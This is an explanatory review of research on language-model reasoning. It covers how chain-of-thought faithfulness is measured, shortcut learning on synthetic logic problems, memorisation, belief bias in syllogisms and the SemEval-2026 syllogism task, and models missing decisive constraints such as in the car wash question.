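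However, the human labels are a weak standard. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that people cannot judge faithfulness because they can't see the model's internal process. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators probably knew which answers were correct. The labels have also changed. In the version Angdembay and colleagues used, 69% of the chains labeled unfaithful had wrong answers, compared with about 52% in an earlier version.

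Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the step-removal test without human labels. They compared chains that reached the correct answer only after a hint they didn't mention with chains that reached it unaided. Step removal again tended to rank the chains in the wrong order, with an AUC of 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the model could already solve the problems in the unaided group, so it would recover more easily from a deleted step. The result confirms that ability affects the measure, but it is not independent evidence that the measure ranks unfaithful chains above faithful ones.

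### How far the measures agree

Tests that measure the same property should roughly agree on the same chains of reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* reports only weak agreement for Llama-3.1-8B on logic questions. Its measure, which removes shared internal features, correlated at about 0.10 with text-based tests and 0.25 with unlearning.

In their later study of hints, Zaman and Srivastava found that the disagreement also depends on the model. Among chains that didn't mention the hint, those from Llama-3.2-3B passed the unlearning test more often than the filler test, while those from Gemma-3-4B did the opposite. Different ways of scoring the same test can also disagree. For one type of hint, Young reports that agreement between two methods of detecting whether a chain mentions the hint was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

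In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to write chains of thought that score well on one measure of faithfulness, then checked whether scores on other measures improved.

Training a model on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved its score on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. That is only moderately better than the half expected from random changes. Training models to be sensitive to added mistakes worsened their paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases. These two tests require opposite responses, since a model should change its answer after a mistake is added but keep it after a paraphrase.

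Training on the unlearning measure improved text-based measures more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. Accuracy rose by 6 to 8% on average on the science questions, so greater ability might explain some of the improvement there. Accuracy hardly changed on the logic questions, so greater ability is an unlikely explanation for that improvement.

Self-consistency is harder to rule out. Sun and colleagues read the chains and found that most improvements shared by several text-based measures came from better agreement between the reasoning and the answer. This suggests that the measures have something in common, but it may be the self-consistency that Parcalabescu and Frank describe.

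### What a convincing test needs

A test is more convincing if the researchers predict its outcome, including the direction. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) predicted how two models should rank from how often they mention hints, then checked several measures against that prediction. Every measure found a significant difference between the models, but one ranked them in the opposite order. Without a prediction, that measure would have looked as successful as the others. An exact prediction is even more convincing. For example, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane specified which wrong name the model should give after a patch.

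Control cases should differ from test cases only in the property being tested. In Angdembay and colleagues' comparison of hinted and unaided chains, a probe given only the question could partly tell the two groups apart (AUC 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B). The groups came from different problems, so some of the apparent evidence of unfaithful reasoning may have reflected problem difficulty. Using the same problems in both groups would prevent this. Tests that edit the chain also need matched controls, such as a harmless edit of the same size in the same place.

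Finally, a test needs a no-chain baseline, because an unchanged answer means little if the model can solve the task without the chain. Liu and colleagues chose tasks that Qwen3-4B solved 15 to 18% of the time without a chain and at least 92% of the time with one. Ideally, they would have reported the same figures for OLMo, the model they trained.

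## Training models on logic problems whose correct algorithm is known

For some logic problems, a short algorithm always gives the right answer. Researchers can train a small model on such problems, control all its training data, and check whether it has learned the algorithm or a shortcut. This is much harder with a commercial model, because outsiders rarely know what it was trained on.

### Forward chaining

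Most of these studies use an algorithm called forward chaining:

1. List the facts.
2. Find a rule whose conditions are all on the list, and add its conclusion.
3. Repeat until the query is on the list (answer "yes") or no rule adds anything new (answer "no").

In Alice's problem, the list starts with "smart" and "cautious". The first rule adds "evil", the second adds "sad", and the answer is "yes". Without the fact that Alice is cautious, the list would contain only "smart" and "evil", and the answer would be "no". For rules this simple, forward chaining finds everything that follows from the facts and nothing else.

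Zhang and colleagues call their collection of such problems SimpleLogic. Each problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, at most four rules per adjective, one to three conditions per rule, and a proof depth of at most 6.

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a BERT model by hand so that it carries out forward chaining without writing anything. The first layer puts the facts and rules into a fixed format. In later layers, attention checks whether each condition of a rule is established elsewhere in the text, and the rest of the layer marks the rule's conclusion as true if all its conditions are. They prove that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that takes up to n − 2 steps. The usual 12 layers are more than enough, so if training fails, lack of capacity isn't the reason.

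### Two samples of the same problems

Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT to answer "yes" or "no" directly. If they had picked problems uniformly at random, over 99.99% would have had the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They therefore generated problems in two other ways:

- Rule-priority: choose facts and rules at random, then use forward chaining to find the answer.
- Label-priority: decide at random which adjectives are true, then choose facts and rules that agree with this.

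Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, and forward chaining solves them all. A model that had learned forward chaining should therefore do equally well on samples from both methods. The table shows BERT's accuracy by proof depth.

| Training sample | Test sample | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
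| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

At depth 6, the accuracy of the model trained on rule-priority problems fell from 95.5% to 57.3%, not far above guessing. A model trained on both samples together scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from the mixture, but still only 55.2% on a variant of the label-priority problems with more alternative proofs.

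BERT is a small model from 2018, and here it had to answer without a chain of thought, so these figures are weak evidence about current models that write out their reasoning. But they show that a model can solve new problems from its training distribution almost perfectly without having learned to do the deduction.

### Statistical features

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to statistical features, their term for properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. One is the number of rules, since adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer. In the rule-priority sample, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80. Extra facts also make "yes" more likely. Longer rules make it less likely, since a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

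The strength of these correlations differs between the two samples, so a shortcut that works on one can fail on the other.

To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced sample in which "yes" and "no" were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the model trained on the original rule-priority sample scored 95.5% on original problems but 88.3% on balanced ones. They say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. However, a model trained on the balanced problems also scored lower on them (94.4%) than on the original ones (97.0%), so the balanced problems seem slightly harder, which could account for about a third of the drop.

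Training on the balanced sample, which removed one shortcut, raised accuracy on label-priority problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the gap remained.

Removing several at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share p of the problems with certain features have the more common answer. To balance them without shrinking the sample, the researchers must generate about

1 / (2 × (1 − p))

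times as many problems. The table shows how this grows as features are combined.

| Features of the problem | Answer is "yes" | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| The same, and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures are for one combination of values, and others may be even less balanced. Researchers also can't balance features they haven't thought of. Removing every shortcut from the problems therefore seems impractical, but researchers can change what the model learns to write.

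### Training on written proofs

In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the BERT experiment and found the same failure. The model trained on rule-priority scored 50.0% at depth 6 when tested on label-priority. They then trained BART, a model of similar size that can generate text, in two ways.

In one version, BART wrote a whole proof and then the answer. After training on rule-priority problems, it scored 63.4% on label-priority problems at depth 6, so it still seemed to use the shortcuts. In the other, BART chose one rule at a time, and an ordinary program checked the rule, added its conclusion to the facts and returned the updated problem. This system scored at least 99.8% overall for every combination of training and test sample.

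Enström and colleagues conclude that working step by step makes a model less likely to learn shortcuts. But the program also made the task easier, because BART only had to find one applicable rule at a time, however long the proof. The whole proofs also worked backwards from the query, while the single steps used forward chaining.

A checking program is not necessary. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to write out forward chaining in full, repeating the list of known facts after each step. After training only on rule-priority problems, it scored 100% on those and 99.9% on label-priority ones. The same kind of model trained without written steps did much worse. Repeating the facts probably helps because each step then needs only the rules and the latest list.

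György and colleagues still consider 99.9% accuracy a failure, because a correct algorithm never makes a mistake. They argue that ordinary training can't be expected to reach this standard, since two different rules may agree on almost every example. For random pairs of 50-digit binary numbers, the rules "the left number is larger" and "the left number is at least as large" differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million billion pairs. Without such a pair in the training data, no learner can tell which rule is intended. György and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of SimpleLogic's creators, that further training can make a transformer worse even if its initial weights solve a logic problem exactly.

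Models trained on written proofs can also fail when the names are new. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on forward chaining and tested them with names absent from training. A standard transformer failed even when only the name in the query was new. It had learned never to write that token, so it left the name out or wrote a familiar one.

When all the names were new, the model also could hardly distinguish them, because training had made its internal representations of the unused names nearly identical. The models could handle new names when Lazić and colleagues kept all the representations fixed at their random starting values. The failure therefore seems to come from how the model represented the names, not from the lack of a general procedure for applying rules.

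### The mechanism in a two-layer model

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025, revised 2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, studied a two-layer model with about 144,000 parameters, small enough to trace in detail. In each problem, the model is given five rules, such as A → B and B → C, and must determine whether another rule, such as A → F, follows from them. It writes the relevant rules in order and then a 1 or a 0.

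After training on 3,072 examples, the model solved nearly all of the new problems. There are about 469 billion possible problems, so it can't have memorised them. It used three operations:

- Completing a rule: after writing "A →", it searches the given rules for one that starts with A and copies the letter at the end.
- Linking rules: after writing "A → B", it finds a rule that starts with B and begins the next step with B.
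- Deciding: at the end of the chain, it checks whether the last letter of the query appears at the end of any step it has written.

In the first two operations, an average of at least 99% of the model's attention went to the expected letter across 4,096 new problems. Maltoni and Ferrara observed the model's activations but did not alter them, so this is weaker evidence than a patching experiment would give. If their account is right, the answer depends on the written chain, because the model searches the chain for the query's last letter.

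Without a chain, even a six-layer model trained on up to 150,000 examples memorised them, getting nearly all the training problems right but scoring close to chance on new ones. A smaller model succeeded without a chain on an earlier version of the problems, but further tests showed that it was counting the different letters, which worked because problems with the answer "no" happened to contain one more than those with the answer "yes".

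Even correct written steps can come after the real work. In another task, the model sees a tree of 16 numbered points and has to write the path from the root to a given end point. The root may have two branches, and choosing the right one can require knowing the rest of the path. A six-layer model solved 99.9% of these problems. It worked backwards from the end point internally, as Brinkmann and colleagues had found in 2024, and then wrote the path forwards. (Paths longer than six steps involve a more complicated process that researchers don't fully understand.)

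A two-layer model scored only 54% on this task, but 99.7% when it could write the path from the end point back to the root, so that each step led directly to the next. The order in which a model has to write its steps can therefore determine whether they help produce the answer or only report it.

### Memorised puzzles

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, tested for memorisation by slightly altering puzzles that a model had seen in training. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is which. A small example is:

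- Ann says, "Ben is a knave."
- Ben says, "We are both knights."

Ben can't be a knight, because Ann would then be a knight too, and her statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says, "At least one of us is a knave", then Ben is the knight and Ann is the knave. A model that has memorised the original answer will get the altered puzzle wrong.

Their memorisation score is

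accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 54 of those after the change, its score is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36.

They trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini separately on puzzles with different numbers of people. With eight people, the score on training puzzles reached about 0.5. Unreliable reasoning can also raise the score, but if both versions of a puzzle are equally difficult, unreliability alone can produce at most 0.25, which is the score of a model with an independent 50% chance of solving each version. A score of 0.5 is therefore good evidence of memorisation.

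The models also got better at new puzzles as they memorised more of the training puzzles. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason while they memorised. The improvement shows that they learned something general, but it doesn't show that they learned a correct algorithm.

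In another test, the puzzle stated that knights always lie. Accuracy fell to almost zero, and Llama's score rose to about 0.8. This was probably more because the models associate knights with honesty than because they remembered particular puzzles.

### ScaleLogic

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, on controlled problems from their generator, ScaleLogic. Each problem gives a set of facts and rules and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows. ScaleLogic builds a proof for each conclusion, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one fact or rule in each. All four conclusions share the same set of facts and rules, so the total number of rules doesn't help the model choose between them.

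They used reinforcement learning and rewarded only correct final answers. The logic had five levels. The simplest had only "if … then", and the others successively added "and", "not", "or" and "for all". At each level, they measured how many training steps T the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on problems up to depth D. The results fit

T ∝ D^γ

where γ rose from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore takes about twice as much training in the simplest logic and six times as much in the richest. The same amount of training reaches much less depth when the logic is more expressive.

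Including easy problems made training more efficient. In the logic with "if … then" and "and", γ was 1.33 when the depth increased gradually, 1.70 when the model saw all depths from the start, and 2.36 when it saw only the deepest problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives some theoretical support by proving that rewarding only final answers can efficiently teach a transformer to follow a series of links step by step, if the training data include enough simple examples.

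None of the trained models learned an algorithm that works at every depth. In the richest logic, models trained up to depth 12 or 14 fell to chance accuracy at about three times that depth. Larger models without this training also lost accuracy on deeper problems. At depth 28, the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. Of six larger models, only Qwen3.5-397B did as well, and it is about 100 times the size of the trained model.

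The comparison shows how much targeted training can achieve, but not that the small model reasons better in general. It is imprecise because each large model answered only 30 problems at each depth, and it leaves out the strongest commercial models.

The training improved performance on other tasks. Training on the richest logic raised the average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49.4% to 60.1%. When the model was instead trained to imitate correct proofs, it solved 97.3% of new ScaleLogic problems, but its benchmark average fell to 24.1%.

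Wang and colleagues also used a theorem prover to check 1,768 responses with correct answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Of the statements extracted from these responses, 94.6% followed from the facts and rules, and in 89.4% of the responses the earlier statements supported the answer. This is good evidence of logical support, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning produced the answers, because the researchers didn't alter the reasoning to see whether the answers changed.

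### From small models to large ones

Success in a small model proves that a transformer can learn a deductive procedure from examples, but as Maltoni and Ferrara point out, it doesn't show that large language models use the same mechanism. A large model has also learned from vast amounts of ordinary text, so it has more ways to reach an answer, including memory and associations between words.

A small model's failure to learn deduction also doesn't mean that larger models can't learn it. BERT's failure on SimpleLogic came from a particular combination of model, data and training, and transformers trained to write out forward chaining largely avoided it. But the failure shows that a high score on familiar kinds of problems isn't enough to establish that a model of any size has learned deduction.

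Lazić and colleagues checked whether the problem with unused names also occurs in larger models, using Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens deliberately left unused. They measured how similar the representations of these tokens were, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The average was 0.78 in the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens, and 0.24 in the 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.01. The effect was therefore much weaker in the larger model. It may also slow training. When they trained the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as names, but only about 500 with adjectives or letters.

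## Separating logical form from content and familiar wording

Alice's problem uses made-up rules, but most arguments are about real things. Large language models learn from ordinary text, where a good argument usually has a true conclusion, so a model can often judge an argument correctly just by checking whether its conclusion sounds true.

Researchers use two designs to tell this shortcut from deduction. The first changes an argument's subject matter but keeps its logical form, so the verdict should stay the same. The second changes a fact that decides the answer but keeps the wording nearly the same, so the answer should change.

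### Syllogisms and belief bias

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two of three terms using "all", "some", "no" or "some … not". A syllogism's validity depends only on its form, so an experimenter can replace the terms without changing its validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) gives an example of each combination of validity and plausibility.

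| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| **Invalid** | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

People find the top right and bottom left cells difficult. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that participants often accepted invalid syllogisms with plausible conclusions. Psychologists call this belief bias. The most influential explanation is that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, analytical one, and that the fast one responds to whether the conclusion is believable.

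In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues reported similar content effects in language models. They tested the models on syllogisms and the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test an "if … then" rule.

### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms from the 64 possible pairs of premises and ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had plausible conclusions, and about 42% were valid. They tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with and without a chain of thought. The table shows accuracy for two of the models.

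| Syllogisms | Qwen2.5-32B, no chain | Qwen2.5-32B, chain | Qwen3-14B, no chain | Qwen3-14B, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| **Content effect** | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

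The content effect is the average advantage a model gets when plausibility points to the correct verdict:

content effect = ½ × [(valid plausible − valid implausible) + (invalid implausible − invalid plausible)]

For Qwen2.5-32B without a chain, this is

½ × [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = ½ × (0.391 + 0.305) = 0.348

A value of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and 1 means that it determines every verdict. Calculating the measure from the accuracies with a chain gives 0.095 and 0.018, slightly different from the published 0.096 and 0.014. Interpreting it also requires knowing the model's accuracy, because a model that called every argument invalid would score 0.

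Writing a chain of thought removed most of the effect in both models and significantly lowered it across all ten. Accuracy rose mainly where logic and belief conflict. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose by 32 points on valid arguments with implausible conclusions but hardly changed on valid arguments with plausible ones. The chain therefore changed many verdicts, mostly from wrong to right. The model still accepted 13% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions.

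### A shared direction for "valid" and "true"

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias in the models' activations. They calculated a validity direction from arguments that the model was about to call valid or invalid, using the method that Cox and colleagues used for "yes" and "no". They calculated a plausibility direction from single statements that the model was about to call true or false.

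Adding or subtracting the validity direction in late layers of Qwen2.5-32B reversed nearly all of the model's verdicts on arguments, and the plausibility direction did the same for its verdicts on statements. Neither had much effect in early layers. The two directions were also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The validity direction's cosine similarity to two control directions, one for harmless requests and one for which of two terms is broader, was only −0.17 to 0.13.

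In some late layers, the plausibility direction could also reverse verdicts about validity, and the validity direction could reverse verdicts about truth. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 higher similarity was associated with a content effect about 0.06 higher.

These results support the idea that the models partly confuse the two properties. But "valid" and "true" are similar words, and steering worked only in late layers, where the model is close to choosing its next word, so part of the shared direction may represent a favourable verdict. The control with harmless requests makes it unlikely that all favourable verdicts share a direction, but "harmless" is further in meaning from "true" than "valid" is.

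The shared direction also doesn't explain why a chain helps. The two directions were about as similar with a chain as without one, although the content effect was much smaller with a chain. Perhaps the written steps give the model better evidence about validity, so the overlap matters less. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave this question open.

They also tried to remove the bias without chain of thought, by adding the average difference between activations in the validity task and the plausibility task. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on belief. In Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy reportedly rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. The 96.70% is identical to the model's accuracy with chain of thought, so it may be a copying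 error.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models confuse validity with plausibility because of their training data. People rarely write valid arguments with false premises, so models see few examples that have one property without the other.

### Belief bias or a habit of saying "invalid"

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Twelve did better when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 points, ranging from below 2 in the strongest models to as high as 46.9 among the weaker ones.

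The mix of problems could account for much of the largest gaps. Poddar and colleagues included versions with invented words, such as "blargs" and "zimons", and grouped the conclusions of these versions with the unbelievable ones. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that called every argument invalid, whatever its content, would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points.

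The measure used by Bertolazzi and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares arguments only with others of the same validity.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, included a task on content effects in 2026. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training. One has the premises "not all canines are fish" and "no fish are mammals" and the conclusion "all canines are mammals", which is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

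The competition had four parts. Systems judged syllogisms in English, in English with irrelevant premises added, in twelve languages, and in twelve languages with irrelevant premises added. In the parts with irrelevant premises, systems also had to pick out the relevant ones. The table shows three teams' scores out of 100.

| Team | English | English, irrelevant premises | Twelve languages | Twelve languages, irrelevant premises |
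|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 37.8 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | 100.0 | 46.3 | 100.0 | 37.9 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | 39.1 | 39.5 | 31.5 | 45.2 |

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used DeBERTa models, which read a text and assign a label without writing any reasoning. They trained them on many thousands of artificial syllogisms covering all 256 traditional forms, some with real nouns and some with meaningless symbols. They also tried several training methods to reduce bias, but the model scored 100 on the English part of the task without them.

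*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each argument with the letters A, B and C in place of its terms. An ordinary program then checked whether the result was one of the 24 valid forms. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) also scored 100 on the English part by looking up the form. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) passed translated premises to a theorem prover.

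These perfect scores show that a system can ignore content without deriving anything. There are so few forms that a system can learn or store the correct verdict for each one. Such a system would show no belief bias, but it would have no method for evaluating an argument that needs a third premise.

### The ranking score

The competition ranked systems on the two parts without irrelevant premises by

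score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

with both quantities in percentage points. Its content effect is not the one defined above. It averages the gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones, and it ignores the direction of each gap. A system that wrongly rejected 10% of valid arguments, whatever they were about, and made no other mistakes would have a content effect of 5.

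The score is also extremely sensitive to single mistakes. The English test had 191 syllogisms, or about 48 for each combination of validity and plausibility. One mistake lowers accuracy in its group by about 2 points, which gives a content effect of about 1.04. The score falls from 100 to

99.5 / (1 + ln 2.04) = 58

When Muhamad and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to judge the English syllogisms directly, it made four mistakes and scored 45.7. It accepted two invalid arguments that had plausible conclusions and rejected two valid ones that contained phrases such as "a number of".

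Kartáč and colleagues calculated what a system with no bias would score. If its true accuracy is a in every group, and each group has N syllogisms, random variation alone gives an expected content effect of about

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

At 98% accuracy and 48 syllogisms per group, this is 2.3 points, enough to bring the score below half of a perfect one. They also compared the entries for the English part with many simulated unbiased systems, and only four entries had a content effect too large to explain by chance.

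In the table of scores, for example, Kartáč and colleagues scored higher than Shaikh and colleagues on the hardest part despite lower accuracy (84.9% against 89.1%), because their measured content effect was 1.4 points instead of 2.9. A difference this small is well within random variation, so the ranking is poor evidence of which system is less biased.

### Familiar wording, different logic

In the other design, the wording suggests a familiar kind of problem, but a detail changes what the model should do. *GSM-Symbolic*, a well-known early example by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), turned GSM8K problems into templates, changed the names and numbers, and in a separate test added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.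 Changing the numbers lowered accuracy, and adding such clauses lowered it much more, but these results are for models from 2024.

In a newer example, which spread online in February 2026, a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The question looks like an ordinary one about a short trip and leaves out the constraint that decides the answer.

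Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking:

preference = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

The comparison prompt was about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that applied the constraint would prefer driving over walking to the car wash at every distance.

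The models' preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97). The constraint lowered the whole curve by 2 to 10 units, depending on the model. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, preferred driving at every distance, but its preference also varied with distance. It only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (0.9), so lowering the curve by 2.5 units was enough to give the right answer.

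These were forced answers, so the curves show what the models favour without writing any reasoning.

### The same question without the constraint

A model may also answer "drive" because driving seems the safer recommendation in general. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a word or two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" means that the object is no longer too heavy to carry, which reverses the better choice. They define

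selectivity = P(choice the constraint requires, when it applies) − P(the same choice, when it doesn't)

A model that always answered "drive" would be right whenever the constraint applied but would have a selectivity of zero. The table shows four of the ten models tested.

| | Makes the choice when the constraint applies | Makes it when the constraint is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
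| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the questions where the constraint applied but fourth when the researchers counted both versions equally. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

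Attempted remedies also look less effective when tested on the pairs. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on an earlier set of questions with constraints but lowered its selectivity by 0.04 on the new pairs. Only one of twelve planned comparisons between prompts showed an improvement in selectivity. A remedy that makes a model more cautious will look successful if researchers test only questions where caution is right.

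### Noticing a constraint without acting on it

A chain of reasoning can state the deciding fact and still end in the wrong answer. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 requests that combine something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined the task 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 45.5%. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed, so these figures don't show how common such mistakes are in everyday use.

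How often a model declines after noticing the problem is more informative. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem and declined in 27.1% of cases, but recognised it and went ahead in 44.0%. So it went ahead in about 62% of the cases where it noticed the problem, compared with about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of these replies may have been reasonable attempts to help with the rest of the request, although the researchers tried to remove requests with a separate, workable part.

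*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap on the car wash question. With only a short prompt that structured its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 attempts and mentioned each time that the car had to be at the car wash. When the researchers placed the same instructions inside a longer prompt written for a real product, it recommended driving in only 6 of 20 attempts. It mentioned the constraint in 7 attempts, but in 5 of those it apparently didn't recommend driving, even though the constraint should have settled the question. These numbers are small, and the study identified both recommendations and mentions of the constraint by matching phrases. It also used only one question, always with the constraint, so the 100 out of 100 result could partly reflect a general preference for driving.

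Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for the unused constraint in the activations of two open models. A probe detected whether the constraint applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in gpt-oss-20b. They then copied activations from a prompt that stated the constraint into a run where it was only implied. This strongly shifted Qwen3-14B towards the right answer but had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b.

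Neither result quite establishes their conclusion that the models know the constraint and fail to use it. The probe may have detected a difference in wording, because the questions came from an earlier collection in which, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues, the versions with and without the constraint differed by about ten words on average. The copied activations came from a prompt that stated the constraint, so their effect doesn't show that the model had worked it out when it was only implied.

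### Shortcut, ambiguity or reasonable reading

A wrong answer is evidence of a shortcut only if the labeled answer is clearly correct. Kartáč and colleagues checked their system's 21 mistakes on 500 of the competition's training syllogisms and found that ten came from wrong labels. In one example, the premises are that all animals are flightless and every bird is an animal, and the conclusion is that there are no birds that are not flightless. This syllogism is valid but was labeled invalid, so a model that rejected it because birds can fly would have received credit.

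Other mistakes came from ambiguous wording. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" could mean that no flower is a plant or only that some flowers aren't. If all roses are flowers, the conclusion that some roses are not plants follows from the first meaning but not from the second. On the test set, six of the system's ten mistakes came from differences like this between traditional and modern logic, and the other four were clear failures.

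Traditional logic also assumes that every term refers to something that exists, whereas in modern logic "All blargs are zimons" can be true even if there are no blargs. The valid arguments about dogs in the first table need this assumption, since "some dogs are canines" follows only if labradors exist. A careful reader who knows that labradors exist might doubt that blargs do, so an argument could seem weaker with invented words even to someone who reasons well.

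With permissions and obligations, the natural reading can contradict the formal one. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) discusses the step from "You may travel to Japan or France" to "You may travel to Japan". Most people would accept it, but it is invalid in the standard logic of obligation. That logic does accept the step from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie". One of the paper's examples of a valid inference goes from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". A model that rejects this inference may just be reading "can choose to" as meaning that the person is free not to.

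The kiwi problem falls somewhere in between. Subtracting the small kiwis is a mistake, since they are still kiwis. But school problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a reader who expects every number to matter might assume that the small ones don't count. A lower score on such problems may also come from distraction, where the model can use the right method but fails to apply it when there is more text.

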